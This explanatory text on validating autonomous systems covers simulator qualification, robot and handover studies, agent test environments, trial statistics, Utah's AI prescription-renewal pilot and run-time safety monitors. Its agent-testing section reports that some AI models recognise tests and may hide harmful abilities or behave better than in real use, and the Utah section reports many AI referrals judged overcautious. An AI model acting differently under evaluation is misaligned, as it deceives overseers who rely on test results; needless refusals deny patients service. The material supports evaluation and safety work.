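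A University of Michigan team led by Ding Zhao used importance sampling in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques* (2017). The team used recorded lane changes to model how human drivers cut in, then made risky cut-ins more frequent in the simulation. A thousand simulated miles then contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of real driving. The result shows how much effort the method can save, but it covers only one type of conflict and a simulated automated car, so it doesn't establish how safe any car on the road is.

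### When to believe a simulator

Engineers check a simulator by running the same test on a track and comparing the results. They should use tests that they did not use to build the simulator, and decide beforehand how much error they can accept. Suppose the real taxi stops in 20.7 metres on average and the simulated one in 19.5. If the simulated taxi stopped 5 metres short of the pedestrian, the error of 1.2 metres would not change the result. If it stopped 1 metre short, the real taxi would probably have hit the pedestrian.

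A simulator that matches reality in one set of conditions may not match it in others. It may predict braking well on a dry track but poorly on wet leaves, and accurate braking predictions do not show that its camera images resemble real ones in low sun.

Errors can also grow during a run. In an open-loop test, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the software and examine its output, which doesn't affect the data that follow. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car moves as the software commands, and its new position determines what the sensors detect next. If the simulated brakes are slightly too strong, the car reaches the crossing later, detects the pedestrian from another angle and may respond differently.

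#### The 2026 ISO standard

On 7 October 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, which provides a scheme for qualifying automated-driving simulators in both open-loop and closed-loop tests (ISO, 2026). Until 2026, there was no internationally agreed way to judge whether such a simulator was trustworthy. The document is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less formal agreement than a full international standard.

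*First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, 5 November) reports that the scheme examines how well the simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how the testers use it. The testers' use matters because even a good simulator can still give misleading results for conditions it was not built to represent. The scheme can support applications under a new UN regulation that requires manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible.

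Transport Canada funded the underlying research. *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, by Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues, describes an earlier part of that work, in which they checked their proposed method against physical tests at Transport Canada's track.

The new document does not cover individual models, such as the simulated camera or tyres, so manufacturers need other evidence for those. It also does not cover how well the automated car drives. A simulator would still deserve its qualification if the car crashed in every test, as long as a real car would have crashed too.

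### A robot arm that met its requirements in simulation

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) explains why the robot in the space-debris project mentioned earlier met some requirements only in simulation. The robot uses a camera to find a good place to grip a spent rocket motor, closes its two-fingered gripper there and pulls the motor closer. The team tested it in a simulation of weightlessness and then on a physical testbed, where a second robot arm held the target and moved it as if it were weightless.

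Two requirements held in simulation but failed on the testbed:

| Requirement | Why the hardware failed | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the target 0.3 to 0.5 metres | A safety mode limited how far the arm could pull | 0.2 to 0.5 metres |
| Grip with a force of 180 newtons | 180 newtons was the gripper's maximum, and it could not always reach it | 100 to 180 newtons |

(The paper's list of requirements gives the pulling distance in metres, but its discussion uses centimetres.)

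The team chose the new ranges from experiments and similar real cases. It also deliberately reduced the grip to 40 newtons, and the target slipped out. This supports the idea that the robot needs a minimum force but not the full 180 newtons. Someone still has to review the change, as with the rewritten property in the Rules of the Air study, and show that 100 newtons is enough for the heaviest object the robot might have to collect.

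Simulation and hardware tests can also agree only because they share a simplifying assumption. One requirement is that the target must be motionless before the robot touches it. The team gave the target no initial movement in either setting, so both tests met the requirement by design. Real debris may tumble, and neither test showed whether the robot could detect tumbling. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still lists the transfer from simulation to hardware as an open problem for this project.

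### Proof, simulation and experiment on one handover

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) used three methods on the same task and investigated why the results differed. A robot called BERT 2 had to hand a table leg to a person. It was supposed to let go only if its sensors confirmed that the person was looking at the leg, had a hand in the right place and was pulling on it. At least 95 percent of handovers had to succeed.

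| Method | First success rate | Success rate after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking | 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% of 100 runs | 87.8% of 500 runs |
| Experiment with ten volunteers | 88% of 100 handovers | No correction |

The simulated robot dropped the leg in 20 percent of runs, while the real robot dropped it only 3 times in 100 in a separate grip test. The researchers gave the simulator more realistic values for the leg's weight, the materials and the robot's joints, and added the sensor errors they had seen in the experiment.

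The formal model had a different mistake. It allowed each sensor to take reading after reading until one was correct, so sensor errors almost never caused a failure. In the experiment, a sensor error usually meant that the handover failed. The researchers changed the model so that each sensor had only one chance per handover. They then added the robot's failures to grip the leg and a software crash found in simulation. The new result is close to what simple multiplication gives:

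0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.88

The factors are the chances that the pressure sensor works, the location sensor works, the grip holds and the software does not crash.

The close match is less impressive than it looks because the three final figures are not independent estimates. The researchers used the failure rates from the experiment to correct both the simulator and the model. The main evidence that the robot misses its target is the 88 successes in 100 handovers. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate was probably between 80 and 93 percent. This result also applies only to trained, cooperative users. All ten volunteers had practised until they succeeded three times in a row, and eight already worked with robots or studied robotics.

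Combining simulation with a physical experiment was more useful for finding mistakes. In one of the 500 simulated handovers, the robot's control software crashed because another program did not respond in time. A fault that rare would probably not appear in 100 physical tests. The experiment, in turn, tested a requirement that the simulation had not, a limit on the robot's speed within 10 centimetres of a person. The simulated robot and person never came that close in any run. In the experiment, they came that close in 90 handovers, and the robot kept to the limit each time.

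### Software agents in simulated workplaces

Developers also use simulation to test language-model agents. For an agent that handles refunds, they might copy a shop's database, build a payment tool that moves no real money, and have another language model play the customer. The agent reads the customer's messages, looks up the order and decides whether to issue a refund. The developers then check what it changed in the database.

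Checking the result can be harder than running the test. A program can confirm that an AI agent refunded exactly £40 to the right account, but it can't easily assess whether the agent explained the shop's policy fairly. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes the AI company Anthropic's approach of using fixed checks where possible, a language model as grader where necessary, and people where the results need further validation.

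Petri, a tool from Anthropic, searches for bad behaviour in AI models. One agent builds test situations and runs the model under test through long exchanges. Other models then score the records and pass the most worrying ones to people. Anthropic and OpenAI used Petri in a joint exercise, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in its own tests. Like the search for aircraft collisions, Petri can find failures but does not show how often they would occur in normal use. The scoring models may also miss mistakes that they would make themselves.

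Simulated workplaces are also less reliable as tests if the agent can tell they are simulated. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can recognise when they are being tested, and may then hide harmful abilities or behave better than they would in real use. A more realistic test environment helps, but developers also have to check whether the agent behaves differently when it has clues that it is being tested.

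#### Why repeated success matters

An agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, even with the same instructions. If runs are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. At 99 percent per run, it is about 92 percent.

The runs may not be independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Consider two agents that both succeed in 90 percent of runs across 100 tasks:

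- The first has a 90 percent chance on every task. It will complete about 43 of the tasks eight times in a row.
- The second always succeeds on 90 tasks and always fails on the other ten. It will complete 90 of the tasks eight times in a row.

Two agents can have the same average score even if one could fail on any task and the other fails only on the same ten difficult tasks. Developers need to run each task several times to tell them apart. The second agent is easier to use safely, because its owner can give those ten tasks to a person.

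Yao, Shinn and colleagues made repeated success a standard measure in *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, succeeded eight times in a row on less than a quarter of the retail tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, but in their July 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe uncertainty about agents' reliability as a barrier to their use. They call for benchmarks that better predict reliability in real use.

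#### The Singapore Consensus on validated deployment

The 2026 Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The fourth, validated deployment, is that tests and release criteria should match how much the agent does on its own, how sensitive its work is and what it can do.

Under this principle, developers build the test environments and grading methods, the organisation that deploys the agent decides how much autonomy to allow in its own setting, and independent evaluators check the agent under realistic conditions. For example, a shop might let an agent with a 90 percent success rate draft refunds for an employee to approve, but require much stronger evidence before letting it pay customers unsupervised. It could also start with small refunds and raise the limit as results come in.

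The principle does not set a success rate or a number of tests, so two organisations could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same agent. According to the companion report, the testing and deployment stage has fewer established practices than other stages of an agent's life. Testing agents one at a time also misses failures that arise when several agents interact, and companies may be reluctant to share what others would need to test those interactions.

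Bengio and colleagues stress that approval should not be a one-time decision. If the shop's supplier replaces the language model behind the refund agent, for example, the shop has to run the tests again.

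## Trial operation, and how much of it is needed

In a trial, a system does its real task before anyone fully relies on it. Situations come up as often as they do in normal use, but serious failures are so rare that a trial without one has to be very long to be good evidence that the system is safe.

### How long a clean record has to be

Let p be the chance that a system fails on any one mile, flight or decision. If failures are independent, the chance of n in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The trial should be long enough that a system with failure rate p would have at most a 5 percent chance of finishing it cleanly:

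(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is about −3, and when p is small the bottom is almost exactly −p, so:

n ≈ 3 / p

A claim of at most one failure in 100 uses needs about 300 uses without a failure. Some of Garmin's test pilots used Autoland more than 300 times. If 300 of those uses involved the final software and all succeeded, they would support that claim.

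Such a trial gives 95 percent confidence, which means that a system worse than the claim would pass less than one time in 20. The probability that a system that passes meets the claim is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on what engineers had reason to believe beforehand.

### Matching the death rate of human drivers

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

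The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for components, which would cut the distance to 64 million miles. At 99 percent confidence, it would be 422 million miles.

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If the cars really are 20 percent better, the amount of trial operation in the last column of the table gives the company an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it.

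| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to match it | Miles to show a 20 percent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Using the crash figures in the bottom row as a shortcut to infer deaths may be unreliable for autonomous cars. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, but an autonomous car's ratio may be quite different. A car that never bumps into anything while parking but sometimes fails to detect pedestrians at night could have half as many crashes as human drivers and still kill more people.

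The benchmark also changes over time. In 1994 the American rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the later fall to better vehicle design. A company that spent 12 years on its trial might match a rate that human drivers had already improved on.

When they wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo's taxis have since driven enough miles without a driver to compare injuries, but they drove those miles in service, after regulators had let them carry passengers.

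### What one failure does to the sum

Suppose that someone dies during the trial. The company can still make its case, but it needs more miles. Let m be the number of deaths that the human rate would produce over the whole trial. The chance of seeing no deaths or one is then e⁻ᵐ(1 + m), and this falls to 5 percent when m is 4.74. Further deaths raise the requirement again:

| Deaths in the trial | m | Miles for the same claim |
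|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

If the company stopped the trial after 275 million miles with one death, it could claim only that its rate was at most 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, which was the American rate in 1994.

Extending the trial only after a death also weakens the result. Suppose a company plans for 275 million miles and adds 160 million if there is one death. A car that only matches the human death rate then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent. The company should therefore fix its stopping rule before the trial starts.

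A car twice as safe as human drivers would still have a 78 percent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, so a regulator who required a trial of that length with no deaths would usually reject it.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The target for airliners is far stricter than any for road vehicles. By the same rule, demonstrating a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours requires about 3 billion flight hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would take more than 340 years to accumulate those hours.

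Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the usual ways around this do not work. One is to measure how the time between failures grows as programmers fix faults, and extrapolate. But the extrapolation has to extend to failures too rare to observe, so nobody can check whether the trend continues that far.

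Another is to have separate teams write two programs, so that one can take over if the other fails. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, well within the target. But separate teams often find the same parts of a problem difficult. If one in 1,000 of the first program's failures coincided with a failure of the second, both would fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times too often. To rule that out by testing, engineers would again need about 3 billion hours.

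Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a clean record says about the future if engineers know nothing else about the program. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running for a billion. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that good design and proofs justify more confidence than this, but saw no sound way to turn them into a figure as extreme as one in a billion.

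Neither paper shows that such software is unsafe. Some airliner software may well meet the target, but a trial cannot establish that before the aircraft enter service.

### What each update does to the evidence

These calculations assume that the software stays the same, trial conditions match those of later use, and failures are independent. The example in ISO 21448 that Betschinske and colleagues analyse relies on similar assumptions, including a constant failure rate. All three assumptions are doubtful in real trials, and software updates make them more so.

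*Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019) estimates that each build of the hardware and software would need billions of varied test miles. If a test reveals a failure and the developer changes the software, the count has to start again because the change may introduce a new fault.

A fleet of 100 cars driving as in the RAND example covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If the company updates the software monthly and counts only the current version's miles, a month without a death supports only the claim that the death rate is at most 164 per 100 million miles. That is about 150 times the human rate, and running the trial for more years would not lower the figure.

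The company could freeze the software to protect its mileage total, but that would leave known faults in place. It could also argue that each version is at least as safe as the last, so the old miles still count. To support this, it might rerun recorded situations with the new software. Such tests can show that a repair works, but they provide less evidence about new faults in situations the cars have not yet encountered.

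Representative conditions matter as much as total distance. Suppose 1 percent of the miles in later service are on snow and the trial included none. If the car is 100 times as dangerous on snow as elsewhere, its overall death rate will be about double what the trial suggested. An update that opens new streets or allows driving in heavier rain creates the same problem, because the earlier miles include no examples of them. Even an update that only makes the car more assertive at junctions can change how other drivers respond to it.

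Failures are not independent when many cars meet the same conditions at the same time. If 100 cars drive through a month with three storms, they log many miles but encounter only three storms. An update that reaches the whole fleet overnight also links the cars' failures.

### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before its trial, such as proofs about its decisions, thousands of simulated tests or the record of an earlier version. Bayesian statistics lets them take this evidence into account. They express their starting belief about the system as a probability, then revise it as trial results come in.

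Take a simplified case in which a car either never causes a death or causes deaths at the human rate. The company wants to be 95 percent sure that it has the first kind. How far it has to drive without a death depends on how sure it was at the start:

| Starting confidence that the car is safe | Miles without a death to reach 95 percent |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 270 million |
| 80 percent | 143 million |
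| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 95 percent | None |

The reduction in trial operation is real if the starting confidence figure is right, but that figure can largely determine how much is needed. Raising it from 90 to 95 percent removes the need for a trial altogether. Two honest engineers could disagree by that much about the same proofs and simulations, and a company has a financial reason to prefer the higher number.

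The problem is worse for the aviation target. Nobody can test for more than a tiny fraction of 3 billion hours, so any conclusion that the system meets the target has to rest almost entirely on the prior.

Littlewood, Strigini and others later worked on conservative Bayesian inference, which answers part of the objection. Engineers state only what they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some value. They then use the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. This prevents hidden optimism in the rest of the prior, but somebody still has to justify the 90 percent.

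Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce road testing. They found several promising methods, but each had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. Simulation has the limits described earlier.

### Silent running beside a human

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the software receives live data and makes decisions, but a human operator does the work. Engineers then compare the software's decisions with the operator's. This is the safest kind of trial because the software cannot hurt anyone. The trial can also collect a lot of data from ordinary operation.

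When the software and the driver disagree, someone has to examine the case to judge which was right. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, the software may have been too cautious, or the driver may have been lucky. Reviewers should also check a few of the agreements, because the software and the driver can make the same mistake.

Silent running has a deeper limit for driving, because the software's choices do not affect what happens next. If the software would have driven 5 kilometres per hour slower than the person, it would have been about 14 metres further back after ten seconds, perhaps behind a different car and with a different view of the junction. The recorded data instead reflect the human's choices. Silent running is therefore another open-loop test, although its input comes from real traffic.

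The method suits decisions that don't affect later ones. If software and a radiologist both read the same X-ray, neither reading changes the next patient's X-ray, so engineers can compare thousands of such decisions and treat each one separately.

### Safety drivers and takeover counts

In a trial with a safety driver, the software controls the car on public roads while a trained person watches and takes over if necessary. This tests how the software handles situations that result from its own decisions, but only until the person intervenes.

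Developers can record each takeover and simulate what would have happened without it, which gives engineers valuable cases to study. A company that keeps its routes, drivers and instructions the same can also use the number of takeovers to judge whether its software is improving.

The count is a poor way to compare companies. Here are two invented examples:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
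| Where it drives | Motorways | City streets |
| Miles | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Takeovers | 5 | 50 |
| Miles per takeover | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Takeovers that prevented a crash | 4 | 1 |
| Miles per prevented crash | 25,000 | 50,000 |

Company A drove 20 times as many miles per takeover as Company B, but its drivers had to prevent crashes twice as often, even though it drove on simpler roads. Company B's takeover rate may be higher because its drivers take over early. There were so few prevented crashes that even the last row is only a rough guide.

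Koopman and colleagues criticised California for having companies report miles per disengagement, the regulator's term for a takeover. They warned that people treat the number as a measure of safety, which rewards companies for driving where it is easy and discourages safety drivers from intervening. Delaying a takeover to protect the company's score makes the trial more dangerous. The count also leaves out errors the driver failed to notice.

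#### Why attention lapses

As the software gets better, the safety driver has less to do. Suppose the car makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 hours. A driver who works 2,000 hours a year would encounter one every five years on average, and then might have a second or two to react.

People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Safety drivers have more to look at than a clock hand, but also more distractions. The safety driver in the fatal Uber crash of 2018 was looking away from the road shortly before the impact.

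A driver's inattention can cancel much of an improvement in the software. If a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 hours and the driver misses one in ten, an uncorrected error occurs every 10,000 hours. If the software improves to one error every 10,000 hours but the driver, now bored, misses half of them, an uncorrected error occurs every 20,000 hours. The software is ten times better, but the trial is only twice as safe. Companies can reduce the problem with short shifts, a second person in the car or a camera that detects when the driver looks away.

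### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Supervision can be slower in medicine, because a doctor usually has minutes to review a decision before it affects the patient. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The state waived some of its licensing rules for the trial.

The system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the medicine's label and a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If it finds no problems, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose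 or renew controlled substances.

#### The rule for reviewing early cases

The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025. It reduces supervision in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every decision before a prescription goes to the pharmacy.
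- For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends prescriptions directly, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Press accounts differ on the size of the first phase. Medical Economics (2026) describes it as 250 decisions in each class of drug, which would be a much larger trial than one with 250 patients in all. The smaller trial would average only 1.3 patients per drug.

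By the rule of three, if physicians found no serious error in the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent. With none in 1,250, it could be as high as 0.24 percent, or 240 serious errors in every 100,000 patients. Reviews of this size are good at finding common mistakes but can miss rare ones. If a dangerous combination of drugs occurs in one patient in 10,000, there is only a 12 percent chance that the first 1,250 patients include a case.

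The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase. A second Utah trial does set one. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that its AI would write first prescriptions for acne, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Two physicians independently review each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. To move on, the company needs 95 percent agreement, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

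A hundred patients are enough to test the first of those targets fairly well. A system with a true physician agreement rate of only 90 percent would have about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 percent. A hundred patients are too few to test the second target, because seeing no serious events among them is compatible with a true rate of 3 percent. Physicians also approve every prescription at this stage, so the absence of harm is partly due to their review.

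#### Results after five months

Utah published Doctronic's first results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. Physicians considered 31 percent of the referrals overcautious.

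When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. That leaves about two renewals per 100 requests that the system recommended but neither physician accepted.

The 97 percent figure is generous because the second physician checked only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, gives a fairer comparison. It reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

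Agreement can also hide errors, because the physicians judged each case on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer would not know about it either, and both could approve a harmful renewal. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent review.

About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office said the reported disagreements posed minor to moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses. The office considered it too early for firm conclusions. The state later removed one drug from the list.

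#### The dispute with the medical board

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the trial. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the trial was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every decision.

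That is a good defence of the first phase, but not of the later ones, when the prescription goes out before a physician reviews it. The American College of Physicians objected to that later practice, opposing renewals that no physician reviews at the time. Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first phase.

Updates can also make trial results less applicable. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since many referrals had been overcautious. A less cautious version would decide borderline cases that the reviewed version would have referred. Errors are most likely in these cases, and the first-phase results would provide little evidence about them. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy at Stanford, has warned of a related risk that once people accept a system, its maker may change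 it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received, which TechTarget describes as "scope creep".

### Taking the person away

To predict from a supervised trial how the system will do alone, engineers have to estimate what the supervisor prevented.

Suppose that a car drives a million miles with a safety driver and has no crashes and 40 takeovers. Based on crashes alone, the upper limit on its crash rate is 3 per million miles. The engineers then simulate the takeovers and conclude that 36 were unnecessary and four each prevented a crash. Counting those four as crashes raises the upper limit for the car on its own to about 9 per million miles. Human drivers have 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, so neither limit is low enough to show that the car matches them. The second limit also depends on the simulation being right about all 40 takeovers.

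Trials with a safety driver leave some situations untested. After a fault, the car may begin to pull over, but the safety driver takes the wheel before it stops, so nobody learns whether it would have chosen a safe place. Police officers and other drivers can make eye contact with the safety driver. Passengers behave differently when there is no one to complain to, and the safety driver may wipe a dirty sensor or close a door without reporting it.

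Only unsupervised running can supply this evidence, so a new system starts with none. Developers can limit the harm by starting with a few cars, low speeds or a familiar district, but small trials are slow to produce results. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need more than four years to cover the 1.6 million crash-free miles needed to show that they match the human crash rate. A hundred cars would need about five months, but would expose ten times as many people each day to a system with little track record.

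Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot studies, with rules that regulators revise as the results arrive. Utah's second phase follows this pattern. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check 10 percent of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires them to check every one. If there are 1,000 patients with one decision each and the physicians find no errors, checking 10 percent rules out an error rate above 3 percent, while checking every case rules out a rate above 0.3 percent. Either way, the physicians review the prescription after the pharmacy has it. A physician who finds a mistake a week later can stop the rest of a 90-day supply, but the patient may already have taken the first seven days of it.

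## Run-time checks and fallback actions

A company that updates its software every month can't validate each version by trial operation alone, but it can reduce how much it has to test in trials by limiting what the software can do. In the usual arrangement, a complex decision-maker proposes an action and a simple run-time monitor checks it. If the action could leave the system unable to recover, a trusted backup takes over. Engineers still have to validate the monitor and the backup, but not every choice the decision-maker might make.

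### The Simplex architecture

This arrangement, which control engineers call the Simplex architecture, depends on the difference between two sets of states. The allowed set contains every state that breaks no safety limit at that moment. The smaller recoverable set contains only the states from which the backup can keep the system within its limits from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is in the allowed set, but it cannot stop in time, so it is outside the recoverable set.

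The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The decision-maker proposes an action, such as holding the current speed.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to by the next check.
3. The monitor works out whether the backup could still recover from that state.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over immediately, while recovery is still possible.
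5. The backup keeps control until the system meets a stated condition for handing it back.

A system that starts in the recoverable set stays there, because the monitor permits only actions that lead to recoverable states. This holds however bad the decision-maker's proposals are, so the decision-maker can be a trained network that nobody knows how to verify. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee fails if the monitor or the backup does not run correctly.

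The Boeing 777 uses a version of this design. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it has a complex controller for normal flight and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the 747's design.

ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, applies the same idea to aircraft under the name run-time assurance. A complex function flies the aircraft, and a safety monitor compares the aircraft's state with set limits. When the aircraft is about to cross a limit, a switch passes control to a recovery function. NASA designed its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, a software framework for autonomous aircraft, to use this standard, as LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) explain in a certification roadmap for the FAA.

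Engineers usually prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with further checks during operation. The monitor tests each new backup plan before relying on it, and if a plan fails, the system carries out the last one that passed. In simulation, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

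A developer can retrain the decision-maker without repeating the proof about the safety limit, which solves part of the update problem. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the decision-maker itself. If a driverless taxi's decision-maker caused the backup to brake every few minutes, the taxi would be of little use.

### When the monitor has to act

Suppose a driverless car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second. Its backup brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The distance it needs is:

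d = vt + v² / 2a = 15 × 0.2 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 metres

The car can stop in time if its clearance, the distance to the obstacle, is at least about 21.8 metres. The monitor has to brake before the clearance falls below that, and how early depends on how often it checks. With ten checks a second, the car travels 1.5 metres between checks. If the clearance is 22.5 metres at one check, the car can still stop. If the monitor lets it continue, the clearance will be 21 metres at the next check, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 3 metres per second even if the monitor brakes then. The monitor therefore has to brake whenever the clearance is below 23.25 metres.

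Sensor error moves the threshold further out. If the distance sensor can overstate the distance by up to 2 metres, a reading of 25 metres may mean a clearance of only 23 metres. The condition of the road matters even more, because a wet surface might reduce the braking deceleration to 4 metres per second squared. Each row of the table adds one allowance to those above it.

| What the monitor allows for | It brakes when the measured clearance is below |
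|---|---|
| Perfect data and continuous checks | 21.8 metres |
| A check every 0.1 seconds | 23.3 metres |
| Distance readings up to 2 metres too long | 25.3 metres |
| Braking of only 4 metres per second squared | 34.6 metres |

These figures assume that the car holds its speed until the backup starts braking. If the decision-maker proposes to accelerate, the monitor has to use the higher speed.

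### How caution causes needless interventions

Suppose that the decision-maker normally starts to brake 30 metres from a stationary queue of traffic. To stop 3 metres short, it must decelerate at about 4.2 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking. A monitor with the 25.3-metre threshold won't intervene when braking starts, or later in the stop, because the required distance shrinks as the car slows. A monitor with the 34.6-metre threshold will brake hard before the decision-maker starts to brake, at every queue, whether the road is wet or dry. The developer could avoid this by measuring how slippery the road is, but would then have to validate that measurement too.

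Real danger is rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more needless interventions than necessary ones. If one approach in 100,000 needs the backup, and the monitor brakes needlessly on one in 1,000, there will be about 100 needless stops for each necessary one.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how disruptive an intervention is. Hobbs and colleagues compare a fighter aircraft with a lift. Lift doors that reopen for no reason delay passengers by a few seconds, so the designer can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the doors on someone. But an unexpected climb can ruin a fighter pilot's mission.

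### What the monitor depends on

If the monitor uses the same camera as the decision-maker and the camera misses a pedestrian, both will treat the road as clear. A separate radar would help if it does not fail in the same conditions. The monitor also has to check its own inputs, because a backup acting on false data can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. For example, a backup relying on a faulty navigation unit might roll an aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground.

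A monitor enforces only the limits that somebody has written down. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports that monitors in the debris-removal study detected faults the team had deliberately introduced. But a monitor that checks grip force will not detect that the robot has chosen the wrong object, and one that checks stopping distance will not detect that a taxi is taking its passenger to the wrong address.

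### Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter jets

The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises a human pilot and has been in service on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. It prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because of disorientation or unconsciousness. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

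The Air Force had tried warnings first. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that engineers fitted six different warning systems to the F-16 without changing its accident rate per flight hour. Unconscious pilots could not respond to a warning, and conscious pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early.

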